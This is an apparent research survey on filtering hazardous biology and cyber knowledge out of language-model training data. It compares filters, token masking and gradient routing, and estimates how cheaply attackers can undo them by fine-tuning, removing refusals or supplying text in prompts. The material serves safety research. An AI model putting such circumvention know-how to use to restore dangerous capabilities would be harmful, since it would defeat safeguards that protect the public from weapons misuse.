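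They compared classifiers by F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines recall (the share of hazardous documents that a classifier catches) with precision (the share of flagged documents that are hazardous). Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what to flag, scored highest at 0.96, but running it over an entire corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94 and was cheap enough to run on all of it.

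The small classifier worked well by itself, but adding Sonnet as a second step unexpectedly produced a model that scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained with no filter at all. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they had used to compare the filters. A developer therefore can't choose a filter by its F1 score alone, and may discover that a filter is bad only at the end of a long, expensive training run.

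### Setting the threshold

The classifier scores every document, and the developer removes those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones. Suppose a corpus contains one million documents, of which 1%, or 10,000, are hazardous. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the classifier flags.

| Classifier | Hazardous documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Total removed | Hazardous documents missed |
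|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 5% false positives | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 | 500 |
| 80% recall, 1% false positives | 8,000 | 9,900 | 17,900 | 2,000 |

Harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 99 to 1, so even a low false positive rate removes a lot of harmless text. About five in six of the documents that the first classifier removes are harmless. The second removes less than a third as much text, but it leaves four times as many hazardous documents in the training data. Chen and colleagues found that when a filter was too aggressive, the damage fell mainly on ordinary biology and chemistry.

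O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They began with a keyword list, which takes very little computation to check. A language model extracted scientific terms from the hazardous papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 that were much more common there than in general biology. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. On labelled test documents it had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 58%, which fell to 44% when the test included web pages. The low precision is not surprising, since the list includes "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells) as well as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola.

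The researchers' strong filter discarded every document the list flagged, which removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. Their weak filter did the same for pre-training, but in midtraining it discarded a flagged document only if the classifier also rejected it, which removed 4.96%. The classifier was still strict, rejecting any document with a score above 0.0105, roughly a 1% probability of being hazardous. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2% of the midtraining documents.

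Filtering shrinks the corpus, so a model might learn less biology simply because it was trained on less text. To avoid this, O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, using some text twice for the filtered models. For the weak filter, they also replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Chen and colleagues drew filtered documents from a larger pool until they had as many as in the unfiltered data.

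Building the two-stage filter and running it over the whole corpus took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training one model. But the filtering run occupied 80 H100 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 needed to train a model. The 0.83% figure excludes the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors, and the time the H100s spent waiting. A developer can filter a corpus once and train several models on it.

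### How much the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. The biology questions in WMDP can often be guessed from the answer options. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question. Before testing their own models, the researchers removed those 405 questions, which left 868. They also used a second format, known as cloze, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The test program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer after the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

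| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

In the cloze format, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests they knew almost nothing. On multiple choice they still scored about ten points above chance, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they had learned general tricks for eliminating options. Filtering hardly changed general ability, and the weakly filtered model's average score went up. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about two points each, so unfamiliarity with the format alone doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

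The experiment probably overstates how well the filter works, for two reasons. The filter's keywords and training examples came from a set of papers that includes those used to write the WMDP questions, so the filter was unusually well matched to the test. The models were also fairly weak to begin with. The unfiltered one answered 53% of the full set of biology questions correctly, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size.

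Chen and colleagues' filter had a more modest effect. At a threshold of 0.939, it lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). They describe this as a 33% reduction because accuracy had been 8.7 points above chance and fell by 2.9 points. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed half of the model's above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions and 84% on cloze questions. Chen and colleagues saw no significant loss in prose, code or general knowledge, though their results for mathematics were noisy. They do not give the model's size, and they did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

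Evidence from a released model is less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After training both models not to refuse requests, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

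This comparison is better evidence about the effect of halving the biology data than about the filters, because the halving is the difference that Wallace and colleagues identify between the two models. The result suggests that removing only part of the material on a subject has little effect. It does not contradict the experiments in which researchers removed nearly all of the material on a subject, because half of a large biology collection is still a lot of biology.

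### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, in some cases with latent adversarial training, which trains a model while an adversary disturbs its activations. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores more than filtering did. It was also more robust when the attacker's prompt contained 16 solved questions. When the attacker altered the activations directly, the version with adversarial training was more robust than filtering on multiple choice. Filtering worked better in the cloze format and, on average, against prompts optimised automatically to draw out correct answers.

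Filtering worked better than post-training safeguards once the attacker could retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on WMDP's hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and found the filtered models more than ten times as resistant. They also tried an attack with 80,000 of the documents that their own classifier had scored as most hazardous, but the models learned less per token from these than from the WMDP papers.

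Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' WMDP scores, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to uncover. The researchers acknowledge that running 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a great obstacle for an attacker who can already run 100. The attacker's main difficulty may be finding enough expert text, since WMDP's datasets and questions alone cost over $200,000 to make.

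Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A filtered model connected to a search engine might do the same once it found the right web page. Circuit breaking largely prevented models from using the abstracts, because it disrupts a model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from.

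The two methods therefore protect against different attacks, and models with both resisted the whole range of attacks best. But no model withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

In addition to filtering, the researchers tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect biology, subtly wrong in one version and blatantly wrong in another, and mixed the rewritten papers into midtraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised WMDP scores, possibly because text that merely sounded like biology made the models better at guessing.

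### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard each document whole, even if only part of it covers the subject being filtered. For example, one document in the training set for Rathi and Radford's classifier is about growing vegetables in water, but mentions in passing that sterile conditions reduce the risk of *E. coli* and salmonella. Such mixed documents are common in their corpus of educational web pages. When they ran a document classifier over it, the classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

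Their alternative is to filter individual tokens, with medicine again standing in for hazardous knowledge. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the token at position $t$ is medical and 0 if it is not. Training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t}(1-m_t)\,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_{t-1})$$

so that the model gets no credit for predicting a medical token. The two versions of the method differ in what the model reads, which is the $\tilde{x}$ in the formula. In loss masking, it reads the original text. The sentences stay coherent, which helps the model to predict the harmless words that follow, but it may also pick up something about the medical words from seeing them in use. In token replacement, which Rathi and Radford call removal, a placeholder takes the position of every medical token. The model then never sees those words, at the price of sentences with holes in them.

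A developer can also leave the hazardous text in and mark it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to use hazardous knowledge only after a special token that the developer's servers control. Because the knowledge remains in the model, the method offers little protection once the weights are public.

Token filtering needs a label for every token, and nobody has a large collection of text labelled in this way. Rathi and Radford produced one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content. They used one that other researchers had trained on the model Gemma 2 9B, and proceeded as follows:

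1. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another picked out the descriptions that concerned medicine. After the researchers dropped unreliable descriptions, 600 features were left.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at four standard deviations above their average.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed.

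The last step is meant to catch phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which the first two words are ordinary but all three together are a medical instruction.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would be far too slow, so they used these labels to train a much faster classifier. It consists of two small language models with a linear classifier on top. One model reads forwards and the other backwards, because the words that show whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term may come after it. The final version had an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, the general-purpose model on which O'Brien and colleagues had based their classifier. Half of the small models' pre-training text came from medical papers, which helped slightly.

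Rathi and Radford then trained models with 521 million parameters on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For any given loss on medical text, token filtering harmed the models' performance on biology less than document filtering did. It could remove as much medical content while discarding less of everything else.

The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, were also tested on exam questions. With either kind of filtering, they scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores, but neither kind noticeably lowered scores in other sciences or the humanities. The two kinds differed more clearly when the models wrote their own answers to common health questions. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with document filtering gave a vague but sensible answer about contaminated food, while the one trained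 with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

### Why the effect grows with scale

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the compute slowdown on medical text at each size. For the largest models, token replacement caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew steadily with model size.

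This does not mean that larger filtered models know less medicine than smaller ones. They still improve, but more slowly than unfiltered models do. Suppose that the medical loss of an ordinary model falls with training compute $C$ as $aC^{-\alpha}$, and that of a filtered model as $bC^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. Setting the two losses equal gives the slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

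Since $\beta/\alpha$ is below 1, the slowdown rises with compute. If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, for example, using 100 times more compute would make the slowdown 10 times larger. A large slowdown can therefore reflect how much medicine an unfiltered model of that size would have learned, as well as how little the filtered model learned.

Token replacement has a smaller advantage over document filtering when an attacker retrains the model. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until their loss matched that of the unfiltered model. The model trained with token replacement needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, and the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. Token replacement therefore increased the tokens needed almost nine times as much as document filtering did, far below the ratio of about 230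 between the earlier figures of 7,000 and 30.

Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison in 2026 and found an even smaller gap. Token replacement required 1.26 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering at 113 million parameters and 2.16 times as much at about 1 billion. Part of that rise may be due to heavier filtering, because they removed 15% of the tokens at the smaller sizes and 20% at the largest. Fine-tuning on 230,000 tokens of medical papers was enough to bring their largest token-filtered model back to the unfiltered model's loss. Two groups have found that token filtering resists retraining better than document filtering, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

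It is also uncertain whether the trend continues in much larger models. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, which would make filtering less effective again beyond some size. Their largest model is very small by current standards, and medicine is a far larger and more widely discussed subject than any weapon. Results for text also may not apply to other kinds of data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering separately on models trained on protein sequences.

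### Mistakes in the labels

Every filter misses some of its target, and a model may need only a few examples to learn from. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labeling errors by randomly flipping a proportion of their classifier's labels before training. Filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most harm. Their best classifier already disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, so a more accurate one might improve considerably on the published results.

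A poor classifier can still be useful if the developer lowers its threshold. It then removes nearly all of the medical text along with much harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. Rathi and Radford found that, with aggressive filtering, larger models came closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss on everything else. But aggressive filtering also raised the loss on harmless text at every model size they tried, so this approach suits developers with compute to spare.

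Token classifiers can also be trained on cruder labels than the sparse autoencoder's. When Rathi and Radford labelled whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of the text around it, the resulting classifier was only slightly worse. They also trained a classifier on labels from a much weaker one, and it became better than the weaker one at classifying tokens but worse at classifying documents. These results are encouraging for subjects in which good labels are scarce. However, the labels came from models far more capable than the ones being trained, and a developer building the most capable model in the world would have no better model to provide them.

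Filtering that started 40% of the way through pre-training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning. A developer who discovers halfway through a run that a filter is faulty has therefore already lost much of its benefit. Rathi and Radford also see an advantage in this. If most of the benefit comes from filtering early, a developer could later teach the missing material to a separate copy for trusted users at a reasonable cost, though doing the same would still be expensive for an attacker.

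### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer would probably want a filtered model to refuse questions about the missing subject instead of answering with confident nonsense. Another concern is that a model must know about harm to recognise it. There is some support for this in the case of toxic language, since models that have seen less of it can be worse at identifying it.

Rathi and Radford tested the idea for medicine by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to decline health questions and answer everything else normally. The model trained with token replacement refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as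 often as medical ones.

Their explanation is that a model never trained to predict medical terms can learn to refuse medical questions just by telling unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic language can't be recognized this way because it consists mostly of words that also appear in harmless text.

The same explanation implies a limit, which Rathi and Radford confirmed in small models. Models trained on filtered data could tell medical text from other text almost as well as models trained on unfiltered data, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer can teach a model trained on filtered data to refuse all questions about the filtered domain, but would have trouble teaching it to refuse questions about one part of that domain and discuss another.

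## How long a filtered model stays ignorant

A filtered model lacks the hazardous material when its developer publishes the weights, but anyone who has that material can then supply it by training the model on it or pasting it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering withstands retraining much better than post-training safeguards do, but they measured this in training steps, not in how much money an attacker would have to spend.

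### The price of restoring viral proteins

The most detailed price estimates come from protein models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by guessing hidden letters. These models help researchers design new proteins but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers typically publish the weights and rely on filtering for safety. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded from its training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

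In October 2026, Aaron Maiwald, Roderick McNeill and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They pre-trained models with the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. Some models were trained on the whole corpus and others on filtered versions of it. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.11% of the sequences). The broadest removed every viral protein and everything that closely resembled one (4.8%).

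Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size, and by more in larger models. It changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.008. The researchers also had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then calculated how well the rankings correlated with laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Between the smallest and the largest unfiltered model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196. With all viral proteins filtered out of the training data, it rose by only 0.071. For non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.23 with or without filtering. Rathi and Radford had already seen the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widen with size in text.

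Most of the damage fell on one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model, they accounted for about 77.5% of the added loss, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. The unfiltered models also predicted this family best, so there was more ability to lose. On the mutation test, the retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering did any harm. The correlation for the influenza family fell by just 0.018, so on that test the filter would have achieved almost nothing for a developer worried about influenza.

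Maiwald and colleagues then took the attacker's part. They fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences that the filter had removed, and noted when each one matched the unfiltered model of its size. They assumed a rent of $4 per hour for an H100 processor running at 34% of its peak speed, which comes to about $3.30 per exaFLOP, or billion billion arithmetic operations. These are the costs for the group of viral proteins on which they report full recovery at each size:

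| Parameters | Compute to match the unfiltered model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | about $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | about $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only every few hundred steps or more. At 3 billion parameters, recovery took at most 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the pre-training total. Larger models learned faster per step but had a wider gap to close, so they needed more tokens overall. At 650 million parameters, retraining made the model slightly worse at non-viral proteins, by less than a tenth of what it gained on viral ones.

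The researchers trained each model only once, so the exact slope of these costs is uncertain. They also stopped pre-training at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, while the effect of filtering was still growing. Accounting for these limitations is unlikely to raise the $79 cost enough to make it a serious obstacle.

### Why the strongest known safeguard is cheap to undo

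Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that retraining the 6.9-billion-parameter language model that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered, to reverse the safeguard, would cost under $100. Four fine-tuning runs had taken about 17 hours on two H200 processors, so one run needs no more than about 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour.

The estimate assumes that the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model. It also assumes that O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack is enough to restore the lost knowledge, although they described the filtered models as still well below the unfiltered one at the end of it. A complete reversal may cost more, but ten such runs would cost only $500.

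The attack is cheap because it repeats so little of the training. It used 305 million tokens, and the original training used 550 billion:

$$\frac{305\times 10^{6}}{550\times 10^{9}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}800}$$

Most of those 550 billion tokens taught the model English, general science and how to follow an argument. The filter left those abilities intact, as its designers intended, so an attacker only has to teach the missing subject, and a narrow subject fills relatively few pages. A filter that spares more of the other material leaves an attacker with less to rebuild.

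Filtering can be the most tamper-resistant safeguard known and still be cheap to undo. At $50 for 10,000 steps, a post-training safeguard that fails within 100 steps costs 50 cents to remove. Filtering raises that cost a hundredfold, which is a large improvement, but most people can afford $50. Filtering also costs the defender far more than the attack costs the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took nearly 300 times as many processor-hours as the attack, though on a somewhat slower processor.

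Compute may matter more for much larger models. In the protein experiment, the cost of recovery rose three- to sixfold as model size increased 4.6-fold, from 650 million to 3 billion parameters. If cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model of 3 trillion parameters would cost $47,000 to $79,000, which would deter a hobbyist more than a government. However, this estimate extends the trend to a model a thousand times larger than the evidence covers.

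For now, the larger expense is usually the data. Public databases hold most of the relevant protein sequences, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably left the cost of finding them out of their estimate. Expert text on weapons is harder to find and, as the WMDP material showed, expensive to assemble. But once someone publishes such a collection, every later attacker can use it for free.

### What filtering did in released models

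Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues examined the worst case, an attacker with expertise in reinforcement learning and millions of dollars' worth of compute. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused, which barely reduced its other abilities. They then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser. The resulting model scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test but one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI considered o3 below its "High" risk level, and it released gpt-oss.

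Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and a pre-training filter doesn't prevent either. With a browser, a model can look up what the filter kept out. Halving the biology data had not noticeably lowered gpt-oss's scores, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains in safety, and that an attacker might gain little from further pre-training on biology. The second conclusion is weaker because they never trained gpt-oss on the documents the filter had removed, which is the obvious way to attack a filtered model. They acknowledge that doing so might have raised its scores further.

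In their work on hacking, training on 264 security challenges barely improved gpt-oss, and web browsing produced useful information in only 4% of attempts. Most of the model's failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. This may point to a different limit of filtering. If hacking ability consists largely of persistence and good programming, a developer can't filter it out without damaging general abilities that customers pay for.

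In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

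In Moonshot's in-house test, a model must find and exploit flaws in real software. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% and a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 85.7%. The cuts doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57 points that the unfiltered version had gained over Kimi K3.

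Kimi K3.1 Pro is a weak test of filtering from the start of pre-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so filtering the new training data could not remove what K3 had already learned. Filtering loses much of its effect even when it starts partway through pre-training, and Moonshot's filtering for this model started after pre-training.

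Moonshot released the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tests how well the two models break into three simulated computer networks. Claude Mythos 5 is a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach its level, although neither model completed the hardest network. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and in December it found that the gap had broadly held. If Moonshot's cuts had set its model back very far, one would expect the gap to have widened. Outsiders cannot measure the effect of the cuts directly, because Moonshot did not release a version without them.

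Thinking Machines, which publishes the Inkling models, has been more cautious about relying on filtering. It is interested in whether curating pre-training data can reduce dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, but *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), its paper, calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". The company based Inkling's release on safety tests, including a worst-case fine-tuning study, and concluded that the model was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of existing open models. For more capable models, it favours releasing in stages, with monitored access or fine-tuning on its own servers before anyone can download the weights.

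Anthropic considered filtering out training data on chemical and biological weapons but chose not to rely on this, preferring classifiers that check a deployed model's inputs and outputs. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, said that removing only directly relevant information had little effect, while removing enough to matter would probably have taken out a very broad range of biology and chemistry. His account is much less hopeful than what Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported in 2025. Wei gave no figures, so it is hard to tell whether the filters failed or Anthropic wanted more assurance than any filter could give. Researchers who favour filtering asked, for instance, whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, and whether it had tested textbook knowledge or practical tasks.

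### O'Brien's second thoughts

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, revised his view in autumn 2026 and now worries that the paper was too optimistic. Its experiments included the attacks that succeed, but he thinks it should have led with them and presented filtering as insufficient for open-weight models. In his view, an adequate safeguard would stop a model from learning the dangerous subject during fine-tuning and from reasoning about it when someone supplies the text. He doubts that more filtering can achieve this and thinks the problem needs new science.

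He changed his mind partly because of what models can now do. In summer 2025 he had discounted attackers who supply the missing knowledge themselves, because someone who already had the right papers, or could find them with a search engine, seemed to gain little from a chatbot. A year later he had AI agents running his experiments around the clock and found them an enormous help, even though he could program well himself. An expert with a hazardous dataset might get the same kind of help by supplying the knowledge and having the model do the work.

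The replies mostly disputed his account of the industry. One person had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. Another argued that the worry was misplaced because companies advertising filtered models tend to publish weak ones. O'Brien offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, and the critic predicted that the weights Moonshot eventually published would be inconsequential. AISI's result makes that prediction look wrong. A third person had become more optimistic about filtering, whereas O'Brien had become less so. Nobody addressed his technical point, which his own experiments and the protein study both support.

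### Whether a model can work out what it was not taught

Another objection is that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general principles, without an attacker supplying it. People invented every existing weapon without reading about it first, so a model that knows ordinary chemistry might do the same with an explosive. A user would only have to describe the desired effect, without naming the device. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the general chemistry or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model for legitimate work. Critics who raised this objection to *Deep Ignorance* in 2025 conceded that models had been poor at this sort of invention, but expected that to change as models improved.

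The objection applies more to some kinds of knowledge than others, because only some facts can be deduced from other facts. A model can't work out the year the World Health Organization was founded by reasoning about public health. Much laboratory knowledge is similar, because it is a record of what happened to work when somebody tried it. A model without that record would need to run experiments or find someone else's results.

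The protein study offers some evidence that models depend on the specific data they are trained on. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some virus families, their 650-million-parameter model became worse mainly at those families. If the model could have inferred the missing proteins from related viruses, the filter should have had little effect. The researchers find this encouraging for efforts to control access to dangerous data.

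Other results from biology are less encouraging for filtering. Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned a filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter allows. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained. Scale, an AI company, studied Evo 2 with Princeton University and others. They found that, despite the filtering, harmful knowledge may persist in the model's inner layers, where common techniques can recover it. This knowledge presumably comes from related sequences that the filter kept.

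All of these models are small or specialised, and none reasons at length as current language models do. These results show that a model can use related data to partly fill the gaps a filter leaves, but not whether a frontier model could fill the rest by reasoning.

### Who still benefits

Filtering helps most against people who have neither the missing material nor the skill to train a model on it. A curious teenager who gets past a model's refusals will get no dangerous information from it if it contains none. Access to a search engine weakens this protection, but the user still has to find the right page, and a company running the model can block or monitor the searches, which nobody can do once the weights have been downloaded.

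Filtering also benefits developers who build products on open-weight models. Benign fine-tuning did not restore the filtered knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' models, so a firm adapting such a model for customer service is unlikely to bring back weapons knowledge by accident. But the result with non-viral proteins suggests that developers should take more care when the new data comes from a related science.

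Filtering is most useful when the missing data is hard to find elsewhere. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it may have to be accompanied by controls on models or on the data needed to retrain them. Removing viral sequences from a model's training data does little if anyone can download them from a public database. If the dangerous part of a subject is recorded only in a few laboratories, filtering the model and restricting those records reinforce each other, because an attacker who obtains the weights has no data to retrain them on. A developer who also wants an expert version for those laboratories could confine the knowledge to separate parts of the network during training and delete those parts from the public copy.

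## Training separate parts that can be switched off

Filtering produces a model with a fixed set of abilities. A company that wants to offer advanced virology only to a vetted biosecurity laboratory has to train two models. If it also wants to control cybersecurity separately, it may need four. Several research groups have tried to offer different abilities to different users from a single training run. The developer trains on all the data but steers what the model learns from hazardous text into a small, known group of parameters, then deletes those parameters from the public version and keeps them in the version for trusted users.

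### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, altered the step of training that spreads each document's effect over all the parameters. After a model predicts some text, the training program works backwards through the network from the loss and calculates how each part affected the error. These values, the gradients, determine how the program changes the parameters. Gradient routing multiplies them by weights that depend on the label of the text. For document $i$ and a unit $v$ that feeds into units $u$, the routed gradient is

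$$\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient through a connection, so the document cannot change the parameters behind that connection by that path. The $\alpha$ values apply only to the backward pass, so the whole network still helps predict the text.

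Cloud and colleagues tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted it to do badly on the fifth of the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added neurons to some layers, trained the model from scratch while routing chosen words in the woodland stories to those neurons, and then deleted the neurons. A few steps of training on the other stories repaired some of the damage caused by the deletion.

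When every woodland story was labelled, filtering resisted retraining best. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, even after an attacker retrained the model on 64 woodland stories. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

Their larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, was rougher. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine" and "COVID", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first did more harm on ordinary web text, where the loss rose by 1.94, than on hazardous biology papers, where it rose by 1.69. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and tested it with a very weak attack, retraining it on two examples from the biology papers. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on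 biology and 0.03 above on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, looked for a version that did less damage. The original method blocked gradients partway through the network, which also distorted the gradients of everything further back. Selective gradient masking calculates all the gradients as usual and only then sets some of them to zero. The developer reserves a few parameters in every layer for the forget domain, in this case biology, and treats each document according to its label:

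| Text | Parameters that predict it | Parameters it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved parameters only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

Text labelled as something else trains the model to manage without the reserved parameters, which softens the effect of deleting them at the end.

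Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer they reserved 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They compared the result with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Expressed as compute ratios, where 1 means as good as an ordinary model, the results were:

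| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.04–0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04–0.05 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The filters score above 1 on general subjects because the researchers replaced the removed articles with more general ones. Masking lost about 5% on those subjects. By this measure, it kept nearly twice as much of the neighbouring sciences as the strict filter, but still left the model with the least biology. Articles on medicine contain much biology that a biology label does not cover, and masking seems to have removed some of that biology too.

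The researchers then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of the ordinary model. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps and 85 million tokens. The strictly filtered and the masked models both needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens, about two-thirds of the biology in the original corpus.

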